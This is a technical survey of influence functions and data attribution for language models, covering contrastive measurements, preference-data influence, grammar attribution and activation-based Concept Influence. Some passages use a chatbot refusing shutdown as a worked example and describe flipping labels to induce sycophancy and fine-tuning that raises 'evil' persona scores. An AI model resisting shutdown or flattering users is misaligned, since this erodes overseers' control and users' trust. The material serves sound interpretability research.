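*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to find the sentences that support weak grammatical preferences, because counting correct choices would give no useful gradient. The loss gives far more weight to pairs the model nearly gets wrong than to pairs it gets right easily. But it gives the most weight to pairs the model gets badly wrong, even if no realistic change to the data would correct them.

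Long completions make the weights more extreme, because their log-probabilities can easily differ by 20 or more. At a margin of 20, the weight is about two billionths, so the average depends almost entirely on the pairs the model gets wrong. Multiplying every margin by a constant such as 0.1 before applying the loss makes the weights less extreme, raising the weight at a margin of 20 to 0.12.

### Preference training

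To train a reward model on human preferences, developers usually have people choose the better of two responses to a prompt x. They then train the model r to give the chosen response y_w a higher score than the rejected response y_l. The loss on one comparison is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the difference between two rewards is a safer measurement than either reward alone.

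Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its margin is

Δ = β[log p(y_w | x) − log p(y_l | x)] − β[log p_ref(y_w | x) − log p_ref(y_l | x)]

where p_ref comes from a frozen reference model, usually the model before this training, and β is a positive constant. The second bracket doesn't change with the parameters, so ∇Δ is β times the gradient of the plain margin. On a single pair, the two measurements rank training examples identically. In an average of logistic losses they can differ, because the DPO weight depends on how far the model has moved from the reference. When training starts from the reference model, every pair has weight 0.5, whether or not the model prefers the right response.

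Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, work out the influence of one preference pair on another. They leave out the curvature, so the score of training pair d on validation pair v is

β² σ(−Δ_d) σ(−Δ_v) (g_w − g_l)_d · (g_w − g_l)_v

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A positive score means that training on d should lower the loss on v. There is a contrast on both sides, so a training pair whose responses differ only in tone can score highly on a validation pair with the same difference in tone, whatever their topics.

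To test the scores, two small models were trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs. The pairs were then split into thirds by their average influence on 3,000 validation pairs, and training continued on each third. The lowest third made the models worse on 300 test pairs. The middle third steadily improved both the loss and the average margin. With the highest third, the average margin kept rising, but the loss fell at first and then rose.

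The margin and the logistic loss can disagree in this way when a few pairs improve a lot and others get worse. If the margins of two pairs go from 1 and 1 to 6 and −1, the average margin rises from 1 to 2.5, but the average loss also rises, from 0.31 to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues interpret their result as overfitting to a small group of pairs. Continued training on one third of the data is also a much larger change than the small reweighting that influence scores describe, so the scores may be accurate for the first few steps but not for later ones.

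Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 human comparisons to favour longer responses, then searched for the flipped labels by their influence on the validation loss. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily.

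The validation pairs define the measurement here. For length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the better response was also concise. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the better response was helpful without flattery. A flipped label scored as more harmful than an unflipped one with probability 0.80 for length bias and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. General validation pairs worked less well than the targeted ones, and pairs from another dataset lowered the figure to 0.62.

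They also searched the original labels with the concise set. People who checked the 100 most harmful comparisons judged 47 to be mislabelled and 38 to be correct. In a random 100, they judged 13 to be mislabelled. Some of the 38 may have ranked as harmful because the longer response really was better, and the measurement counts support for long responses as harmful.

Curvature may matter less for finding helpful preference data than for finding harmful data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found that plain gradient similarity was better than influence functions at identifying helpful comparisons for a reward model, but possibly worse at identifying harmful ones. This result comes from one small dataset.

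### Looking for a known property

A ranking is hard to check when nobody knows which documents taught the model something. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore trained GPT-2-style models on corpora with and without a chosen property, ranging from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, they kept the queries that the model trained with it got right and the model trained without it got wrong. They then ranked training sentences by the contrast and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

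They studied four points of English grammar, along with facts that link two entities. One of the four concerns negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question. These are the best results from three attribution methods, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Property | Preferred | Dispreferred | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier after existential "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 86% |
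| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 50% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 51% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts | Paris is in France | Paris is in Germany | 35% |

A model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia reached only 26% on facts. K-FAC gave the best results for grammar, and TrackStar the best for facts.

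Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone. This worked about as well as the contrast for "there", wh-islands and facts, but much worse for polarity items and reflexives. One possible reason is that "Which girls ran?" has an unusual form that already stands out in its gradient, whereas "The boy hurt himself" resembles many sentences about boys and injuries, and the contrast removes that resemblance.

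Applied to the same contrast, BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best gradient method on wh-islands, and did worse than that method on everything else. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because subtracting the BM25 scores of "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" leaves only the pronouns, which are the same words the study searched for to identify sentences with reflexives. For facts, the subtraction leaves only the names of the two candidate answers, so a sentence that mentions France scores about as well as one that mentions both France and Paris.

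The gradient scores had a similar weakness. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for facts named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some of the 66% may still have helped the model learn the fact. The filter also removed sentences that named one entity if it was rare, but a sentence had to name both to count as a hit. The filtered model still got 398 of the 659 corpus-supported facts that the full Wikipedia model got right.

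The grammar results have their own measurement error. When the researchers checked the wh-island filter by hand, its precision and recall were both only 62%, so some apparent hits are wrong and so are some apparent misses. Many of the misses were also related to the property. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but its pronoun agrees with "boy".

### Removing the indirect evidence

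Dai and colleagues tested whether such related sentences matter by removing them and retraining. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, changing only the random initialisation. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they averaged the logistic margin loss over 307 to 462 sentence pairs and scored every training sentence by its influence on this average. They excluded the sentences that directly contained the phenomenon and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence.

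They then retrained each model without those 60,000 sentences, keeping the initialisation and data order the same, and tested it on pairs not used for scoring. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than the control did for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss, averaged over the models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across the phenomena, with a median of about 12.

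An attribution method can have a low hit rate and still find sentences that affect the model's behavior. For reflexives such as "themselves" whose subject contains a relative clause, direct examples made up only about 0.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. Yet removing the indirect evidence lowered the score by 28.6 points more than removing random sentences did. A typical indirect sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural reflexive but no relative clause.

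The damage was also mostly limited to the phenomenon whose evidence was removed. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on another. One would expect this if the contrast had cancelled most of what ordinary English sentences have in common. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect, because removing the 60,000 best BM25 matches did less harm for every phenomenon.

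For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence, removing 60,000 direct examples also did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. But Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones by influence, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence is more useful in general.

The largest effects need some caution. On one phenomenon, accuracy fell from 55% to 6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The retrained models preferred the ungrammatical sentence almost every time, which is more than forgetting a rule would normally explain. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for grammar the models had barely learned, the removal may only have shifted preferences tied to the templates used for the test sentences. The scoring pairs came from the same templates.

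The experiment supports the contrastive measurement but doesn't compare it with a simpler one. That comparison would require ranking the same corpus by the log-probability of the grammatical sentences alone and repeating the retraining.

### Choosing the alternative

A good alternative differs from the original only in the feature the analyst wants to explain. Ladhak and colleagues edited each wrong output by hand to get the closest correct version, because a prompt can have many correct answers. For code, *RightDiff* (2026) describes a dataset that pairs working programs with versions containing deliberate bugs. The dataset excludes comments that mention the error, because they would reveal which program is faulty without any need to understand the code.

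Even careful edits can change more than one thing. In one example from Ladhak and colleagues, the model placed a coffee shop in the city centre. The correction moves the shop to the riverside but also adds that it is English. Documents that affect only the word "English" will therefore receive a score when the two versions are contrasted, even though the contrast is meant to explain the location. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) addresses a related problem in training pairs by comparing the gap between two responses on the intended criterion with the gap in their overall scores, and dropping pairs where style seems to account for the difference. One could screen query pairs in the same way.

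A contrast can test something other than what it was designed to test. A standard grammar test pairs "Many skateboards also roll" with the ungrammatical "Many skateboards ever roll". A model that has never seen "ever" will assign the second sentence a very low probability and pass, even though it has learned nothing about where "ever" may appear. Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing polarity items such as "ever" from a 130-million-token corpus raised accuracy on the full set of such tests from 47% to 63%. They switched to naturally occurring sentences and kept the polarity item in both versions.

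"Herself" is only one of the wrong words that could follow "The boy hurt", and Germany is only one wrong answer about Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much they lowered the probability of the wrong completion alone, the results were worse than when they ranked by the correct one. An analyst can average the contrast over several alternatives, which weights them equally, or use log p(y⁺) − log Σ p(y⁻), where the sum runs over the alternatives and likelier ones get more weight. If the top documents change a lot when one plausible alternative replaces another, the ranking mainly reflects the choice of alternative.

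Each extra token usually lowers a completion's log-probability, so the margin between two completions tends to favour the shorter one. In Sindlinger and colleagues' models, "himself" is two tokens and the other reflexives are one each. Judging the models by average log-probability per token cut the number of usable reflexive queries from 354 to 222 and raised K-FAC's hit rate from 30% to 46%. For polarity items, the same change cut the number of usable queries from 33 to 8 and lowered the hit rate from 51% to 28%.

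Dividing each log-probability by its completion's length also prevents the shared tokens from cancelling. Suppose y⁺ and y⁻ share their first 10 tokens, and then y⁺ has 1 more token and y⁻ has 2 more. A document that raises the log-probability of the shared part by 3 scores 0 on the plain margin but 3/11 − 3/12, or about 0.023, on the difference of means. A document that raises only the log-probability of y⁺'s ending, by 0.2, scores 0.018 on the difference of means and ranks below the first document. Choosing alternatives with the same number of tokens avoids both problems.

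**Normalising before subtracting.** If query gradients are rescaled to unit length, the difference between two scores no longer equals the score of the difference, and the same problem affects sums. Suppose the gradient of log p(y⁺) is (4, 3) and that of log p(y⁻) is (4, 0), where the first number represents what the completions share. The plain difference is (0, 3), so the shared part cancels. After rescaling, the gradients are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and their difference is (−0.2, 0.6), so the shared part no longer cancels.

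This can reverse a ranking. Say that extra weight on document D moves the parameters in the direction (−0.96, 0.28), and extra weight on E moves them in the direction (0.8, 0.6):

| | Subtract the gradients | Rescale, then subtract |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| E | 1.80 | 0.20 |

E does more to raise the margin, but D ranks first after rescaling because it works against what the two completions share. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract cosine scores, so their contrast has this problem. The error may be small for sentences that differ by one word, whose gradients probably have similar lengths, but it could be large for a long refusal and a one-line consent. Subtracting the gradients first avoids it. Dai and colleagues do this by computing a single gradient for the whole contrastive loss, and they rescale only the training gradients.

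## Attributing what a text says rather than how it is worded

A chatbot that refuses to be shut down could phrase its refusal in many ways. A training document can raise the log-probability of the reply it gave by making refusal more likely, or only by making that particular wording more likely. Subtracting the log-probability of an alternative reply cancels what the two replies share, but not the phrasing found in only one of them.

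To separate the two effects, let S be the set of all replies that say the same thing as the sampled reply y, and let P(S | x) be their total probability. Then

log p(y | x) = log P(S | x) + log [p(y | x) / P(S | x)]

The first term measures the content of the model's output, and the second measures its wording given that content. Influence is linear in f, so a document's score on y is the sum of its content score and its wording score, and a ranked list shows only that sum.

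### Word matches, themes and word order

In the shutdown example, the small model's top texts shared short strings with the reply, while the large model's top text was a story about a ship's computer. Other high-ranking texts for the large model were even further from the reply's wording, including one about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert and another about a quarrel between the parts of a chronically ill body. Grosse and colleagues saw the same difference when a chatbot planned paperclip production as a superintelligent agent would. One influential text for the 810-million-parameter model was the word "paper" repeated over and over, while nearly all the top texts for the 52-billion-parameter model were articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The measurement was a log-probability for both models, so how strongly the ranking favors texts with similar wording depends on the model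 as well as on f.

The choice of layers also affects whether the top-scoring texts share the completion's wording or its subject. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index", Grosse and colleagues computed scores from one third of the network's layers at a time. The top texts for the lower and upper thirds shared words with the completion, while the top text for the middle third discussed economic indicators in general.

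They also tested word order with invented facts, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. The prompt ended just before the name, and they measured how much made-up training sentences influenced the completion. Rewording a sentence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first greatly reduced the influence. Deleting everything about the presidency from those reversed sentences made almost no difference, so the remaining influence came almost entirely from the name. Order also mattered for translation. When they put the Mandarin before the English in one influential English-to-Mandarin text, its score fell from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text by itself.

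Word counting can't explain this, because BM25 gives a sentence the same score in any order. The attribution scores reflect what helps the model predict these tokens after this prompt, not meaning, since both orders state the same fact. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the network represents what it has read in its lower layers and makes its detailed predictions in its upper ones, so learning from the reversed sentence updates the wrong part. They add that full training might still generalise across word orders, even though these local scores don't.

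### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

For factual questions, researchers can test separately whether a document states the answer and whether training on it makes the model more likely to give that answer. Chang and colleagues ran both tests on 5,415 facts with an 8-billion-parameter model. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and then all 365 million passages of the model's training corpus, C4. Besides TrackStar and BM25, they tried Gecko, a text-embedding model that compares texts by overall similarity instead of exact words. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. The last column is the average change in the answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage.

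| | MRR | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia: Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| Wikipedia: TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| C4: BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| C4: Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| C4: TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Gecko's passages affected the model least in both searches, so a better match in meaning doesn't make a document more influential. Wikipedia sentences known to state the facts raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar.

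Of TrackStar's top passages from C4, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name, which may make that answer more likely whatever the question is. Other passages supported an inference to the answer. For example, for a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam.

The test in the last column favors TrackStar, because a gradient score estimates something very close to the effect of one training step. The test also measures a passage's effect on the already trained model, not its effect when the model first saw it. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learns very common facts early, after which the gradients for those facts shrink. As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's MRR rose, which means that the passages it ranked as most influential stated the fact more often.

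Some tools are designed to match only wording. *OLMoTrace* (2025) highlights the spans of a reply that occur word for word in an open model's 4.6 trillion training tokens, and shows the documents that contain them. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with EK-FAC influence on 100 prompts, 100,000 documents and six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their documents in common, where chance would give 0.1%. Of BM25's top 100, 34% were in the influence method's top 1,000, and 28% of the influence method's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000. These figures are averages, and the lists overlapped almost completely for some prompts and not at all for others.

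A common shortcut is to filter a corpus with BM25 before computing influence. Anders and colleagues mixed each method's top documents with random ones and tested whether the other method could tell them apart. Influence scores ranked a BM25 document above a random one with probability 0.83. BM25 ranked an influential document above a random one with probability only 0.63, so a BM25 filter would discard many influential documents. The discarded documents presumably share few words with the query, in which case the filter favours wording before the measurement function is applied.

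### Is word overlap an error?

If f is the log-probability of an exact text, a document that shares the text's words may well be a true cause of f's value. The mistake is using f to answer a question about what the text says.

Anders and colleagues' comparison of estimators supports this. Overlap with BM25 in the top 100 rose from 1% with plain gradients to 11% with EK-FAC, whereas better curvature estimates should have removed word matches if crude approximations were causing them. The evidence is weakened because they ranked documents by the size of the influence regardless of sign, and because their loss appears to cover the prompt as well as the reply, which would favour documents that repeat the prompt.

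Some matches are artefacts. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments with facts, most of the top sentences named only one of the two entities, and 22% of the top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame the fragments on unit-length scaling, which gives a single mention a lot of weight when the text is short.

In their grammar experiments, the top sentences that contained the right construction usually repeated the query's key word. A different key word, such as "ever" for a query with "anymore", appeared in about 30% of these sentences for polarity items, 11.3% for "there" sentences, and under 3% for reflexives and wh-islands. It is hard to call the repeated word irrelevant here, because knowing how to use "himself" is partly knowledge about that word.

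An analyst could settle individual cases by retraining the model without the documents that share the reply's wording, then measuring both log p(y | x) and log P(S | x) in the new model. If only log p(y | x) fell, those documents would have contributed to the reply's wording but not its content.

### Tracing facts and tracing style

Sometimes an analyst wants to trace style, for instance when a model writes like a particular novelist. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* tests the DABGO method on both content and style. Starting from the trained model, DABGO takes ten optimisation steps that make a generated text more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely. It then computes each training passage's loss under the two resulting models and ranks passages by the absolute difference.

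For small steps, this is close to an ordinary influence score. The two models differ by about 2ηF⁻¹∇ℓ(y), where ℓ(y) is the loss on the generated text, η is the total step size and F is a diagonal curvature matrix. The losses on a training passage z therefore differ by about

2η ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y)

So the measurement is still the log-probability of one exact text, without the sign. The formula doesn't separate facts from style. In the experiments, the choice of training data is meant to do that. One GPT-2-style model was trained on Wikipedia abstracts, whose style is mostly uniform, and another on Project Gutenberg books, whose authors write very differently from one another. The scores below are the average absolute change in the generated text's likelihood, in percent, after one training step on the top passage or the top ten.

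| | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

BM25's best single passage from Wikipedia changed the likelihood more than any other method's. This is direct evidence that a passage can affect a text's probability by sharing words with it. BM25 was much weaker on the novels, where a style can continue without repeating words. With more passages, DABGO moved ahead on both corpora. It also did best in a small retraining test on four texts generated by the Gutenberg model.

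On Wikipedia, TrackStar did little better than random passages, although Chang and colleagues had found it about twice as effective as BM25. The DABGO experiments left out TrackStar's correction for gradients that the queries share, but in Chang and colleagues' tests TrackStar easily beat BM25 even without it. The two studies also differed in model size and in whether they used whole generated sentences or short answers, so the ranking of methods may not carry over from one kind of query to another.

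The printed examples also don't clearly separate content from style. For a sentence about ancient Rome, DABGO's top Wikipedia passage contains the same phrase, "centered on the city of Rome". For a Civil War scene, its top passage comes from the same novel as the prompt, so the two share a narrator, subject and vocabulary. The highlighted words include "I" but also "flag" and "bullets".

### Measuring a set of wordings

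There are several ways to make f depend less on one phrasing. The simplest is to mask all but the tokens that carry the content. If C is the set of their positions,

f_C = Σ_{t∈C} log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

This removes function words and pleasantries, but attribution can still depend on which content words a text uses. In the Astrobia experiment, the completion was only a name, and sentences with the name in the wrong place kept some influence because they contained it.

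Averaging over K paraphrases y₁, …, y_K gives

f_avg = (1/K) Σ_k log p(y_k | x)

The query gradient is then the average of the paraphrases' gradients, so effects specific to one wording shrink. Effects common to all the paraphrases remain, including those of their writer's style. The average also weights every wording equally, even one the model would almost never produce.

The third option measures the total probability of the set directly:

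f_S = log Σ_k p(y_k | x)

Its gradient follows from the chain rule and from ∇p = p∇log p:

∇f_S = Σ_k ∇p(y_k | x) / Σ_j p(y_j | x) = Σ_k w_k ∇log p(y_k | x), where w_k = p(y_k | x) / Σ_j p(y_j | x)

Each wording's weight is its share of the total. Suppose the set has only two wordings. The model gives "I do not consent" a probability of 0.06 and "I would rather you didn't" a probability of 0.02, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. It happened to produce the first. Here are invented scores for three documents:

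| | First wording | Second wording | Average | Log of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style guide that prefers formal phrasing | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Transcript that quotes the first wording | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Story about a robot that begs to stay on | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The style guide ranks first on the sampled wording alone and last on the total, because it moves probability from one refusal to the other without making refusal more likely (0.06 × 1 − 0.02 × 3 = 0). Its average score is −1, which wrongly suggests that it discourages refusing. Subtracting the last column from the first gives each document's effect on the choice of wording, which is 1.0 for the guide, 0.3 for the transcript and 0 for the story.

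The wordings in the total must be mutually exclusive, so each must include the end of the reply. Otherwise "No" would also count every reply that begins with "No". With long replies, one wording usually accounts for nearly all of the total. If two paraphrases have log-probabilities of −40 and −45, the first has a share of 99.3%, and f_S is almost the same as the log-probability of that text alone. A handwritten list will also cover only a tiny part of the ways to write a paragraph. Sampling many replies from the model and keeping those with the right meaning avoids the list, because the unweighted average of their gradients estimates ∇log P(S | x). This works only if the model produces such replies often enough to be sampled, and someone still has to decide which replies are equivalent.

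An analyst can also contrast two sets, for example by subtracting the log-total of consents from the log-total of refusals. For facts, it may be more useful to vary the wording of the question. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark with three templates for each relation, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". They counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer under all three.

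TrackStar suppresses what a group of queries has in common. Chang and colleagues noticed that many top passages merely matched the query template, so they estimated the curvature matrix partly from the queries' own gradients, which gives less weight to directions that all the queries share. This raised the MRR in the Wikipedia search from 0.295 to 0.365 and slightly increased the passages' effect on the model's predictions. The correction needs many queries with the same format and different content, so it wouldn't help with a single refusal.

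*Select or Project?* (2026) proposes checking gradient methods by paraphrasing each fine-tuning example, using the paraphrase as the query, and testing whether the method ranks the original first. A method that fails can't be trusted to match texts by content. Passing is weaker evidence, because a paraphrase often keeps many of the original's words.

### An internal direction instead of the output

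A behaviour such as flattery has no manageable list of equivalent texts, so *Concept Influence* measures something inside the model. As the network processes a text, each layer produces a vector of numbers called its activations. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of these vectors that corresponds to a concept, for instance by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations. They can also get a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set.

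If v is such a direction and a(x; θ) is the activation vector at the chosen layer, the measurement is

f_v(θ) = v · a(x; θ)

A document's influence is then

I(z; f_v) = −∇f_v(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

and a positive score means that extra weight on z raises the concept's activation on the text x. (*Concept Influence* prints this formula without the minus sign, so its scores as written have the opposite meaning.) The model no longer has to predict the words of x, but x still matters, because the activation is measured while the model reads it.

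The paper then simplifies the formula in steps until it contains no gradients. J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters.

1. By the chain rule, ∇f_v = J_testᵀv. Likewise, the part of the training gradient that matters here is J_trainᵀ∇_aL(z), where ∇_aL is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations.
2. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score becomes −vᵀM∇_aL(z), where M = J_test J_trainᵀ.
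3. Replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves −v·∇_aL(z). The test text has now dropped out completely.
4. Replace −∇_aL(z) with the difference between the activations on the training answer y and on the answer y′ that the model would give to the same prompt. This gives the projection difference, v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].
5. Leave out the model's own answer. This gives the vector filter, v·a(x, y).

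The paper describes the methods that need less compute as first-order approximations, but that overstates the justification for the later steps. Setting M to the identity assumes that a change learned from one text carries over in the same way to every other text. Step 4 relies on the idea that training pulls the activations towards those of the training answer, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the algebra.

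Step 5 loses the comparison with the model's own answer. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 8 on the "evil" direction where the model's own answer has 7.5, and another has 5 where the model's own has 1. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher, 8 to 5. The projection difference ranks the second higher, 4 to 0.5, because the first would teach the model little that it doesn't already do.

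### Filtering and retraining

The main test used persona vectors, directions that an earlier project had extracted for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each of four datasets in turn: slanted political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school maths with errors. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the training examples with each method, retrained on selected parts, and had a judge model score how evil the answers were.

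Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on a small selection of the most influential examples from the insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 10%, compared with about 1% for the full dataset. The vector filter and the projection difference beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but they were much less reliable on maths errors, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

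The cheap methods save a lot of time. For 1,000 training examples, not counting the work of fitting the curvature matrix, the times were:

| | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model has to write its own answer to every training prompt. Concept Influence takes about as much compute as ordinary influence functions. In a summary of *Concept Influence*, its researchers recommend the gradient version when the training data look very different from the behaviour under study, and the versions that need less compute when the two are similar.

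The versions that need less compute did well on real data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which roughly 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10%.

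To see what the methods were finding, the researchers grouped training examples by sparse-autoencoder features and added up the influence of each group. For a reply that urged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the top groups for influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and food, while those for Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The paper also reports that Concept Influence's top group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for influence functions, but that ratio means little because Concept Influence measures a change in activation and influence functions measure a change in loss.

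The gain over influence functions may not come entirely from the concept. An activation at layer 20 doesn't depend on any later layer, so Concept Influence leaves out the parameters above layer 20. Grosse and colleagues found that upper layers produced more word matches than middle ones. A fair control would measure the ordinary loss but use only the gradients up to layer 20.

### When the direction misses the concept

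A direction in a model's activations can also reflect wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a text with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares its words but not its meaning. In both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the text's activations are sometimes closer to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's. A probe trained on such activations could learn vocabulary that happens to accompany a trait, and f_v would then be sensitive to wording, like the log-probability it replaced.

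There is evidence that persona vectors capture more than wording. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and added them to the activations of the finished chat model, where they still pushed behaviour towards the corresponding traits. A direction that still works after so much further training is unlikely to reflect only a few phrases. But steering shows only that adding the direction can produce the trait. The model may also produce the trait in other ways, and a training text can promote it without activating the direction.

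The maths errors look like a case of this. Telling a child that half of 48 is 96 isn't evil, so the text should have a small projection on the "evil" direction, yet training on many such answers made the model behave worse. The vector filter measures only the text itself, whereas Concept Influence estimates how training on the text would change later activations, which probably explains why it worked better. The filter could also make the opposite error. A history of slavery could have a large projection because of its subject, even though training on it needn't make a model cruel.

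The retraining results are good evidence that the vectors track what the judge model scores. They are weaker evidence that the vectors track evil in a broader sense, because the vectors and the judging procedure come from the same earlier project and may both reflect its idea of the trait.

Before ranking any data, an analyst can test whether a direction measures a concept or the wording that usually goes with it. For flattery, the analyst can compare scores for flattery in unusual words with scores for sincere praise that uses a flatterer's vocabulary. If the sincere praise scores higher, the direction is measuring wording. A direction that passes this test could still be the wrong one for a given dataset, so the analyst has to check the retrained model's behaviour as well as its activations.

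## Attributing accuracy, judge scores and rewards

People who use a language model usually care about a score computed outside the model, such as its accuracy on exam questions or the mark a judge model gives its essays. These scores have no useful gradient, so they can't be used directly in the influence formula.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option with the highest probability. The right option has a probability of 0.40, and the next most likely option has 0.35. A tiny change in the parameters shifts both probabilities but not the model's choice, so accuracy on this question stays at 1 and its slope is zero. Accuracy changes only where two options tie for the highest probability, and its slope is undefined there because it jumps.

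A judge's score has a different problem, because the model samples its reply one token at a time and the judge scores the finished text. Changing the parameters changes how often the model writes a given text, but not that text's score. A reward model is differentiable, but its input is a list of discrete tokens, and the chain rule can't carry a gradient back through the random choice of a token. Verma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems*, make the same point about other common metrics, including BLEU, which compares a text's word sequences with those of a reference.

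An analyst can replace such a score with a smooth surrogate, take the gradient of the score's expected value, or retrain the model on many subsets of the data and fit the score directly.

### The log-probability of the correct answer

The usual surrogate for accuracy is the log-probability of the correct answer. Ruis and colleagues tested whether documents that matter for the loss also matter for accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test with free-form answers, and ranked the examples by their influence on 50 validation questions. They then removed the top examples, fine-tuned the original model again five times, and measured accuracy on the same 50 questions:

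| Examples removed | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |

The results on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, are similar but weaker. Removing the 2,500 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest, out of 10,000, left accuracy at 74%, compared with 81% for random removal.

This is good evidence that the surrogate works for an average over many questions, but not that it can predict which answer will flip. Ruis and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how many documents must be removed to flip an answer. The curvature correction also seemed to matter less for accuracy. Relative to random removal, removing 300 examples chosen with EK-FAC from a set of Wikipedia text raised GPT-2's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) three times as much as removing 300 chosen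 with TracIn. The two methods were much closer on DROP accuracy. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this is because they trained for only one epoch in the accuracy tests, but some precision may also be lost in going from loss to accuracy.

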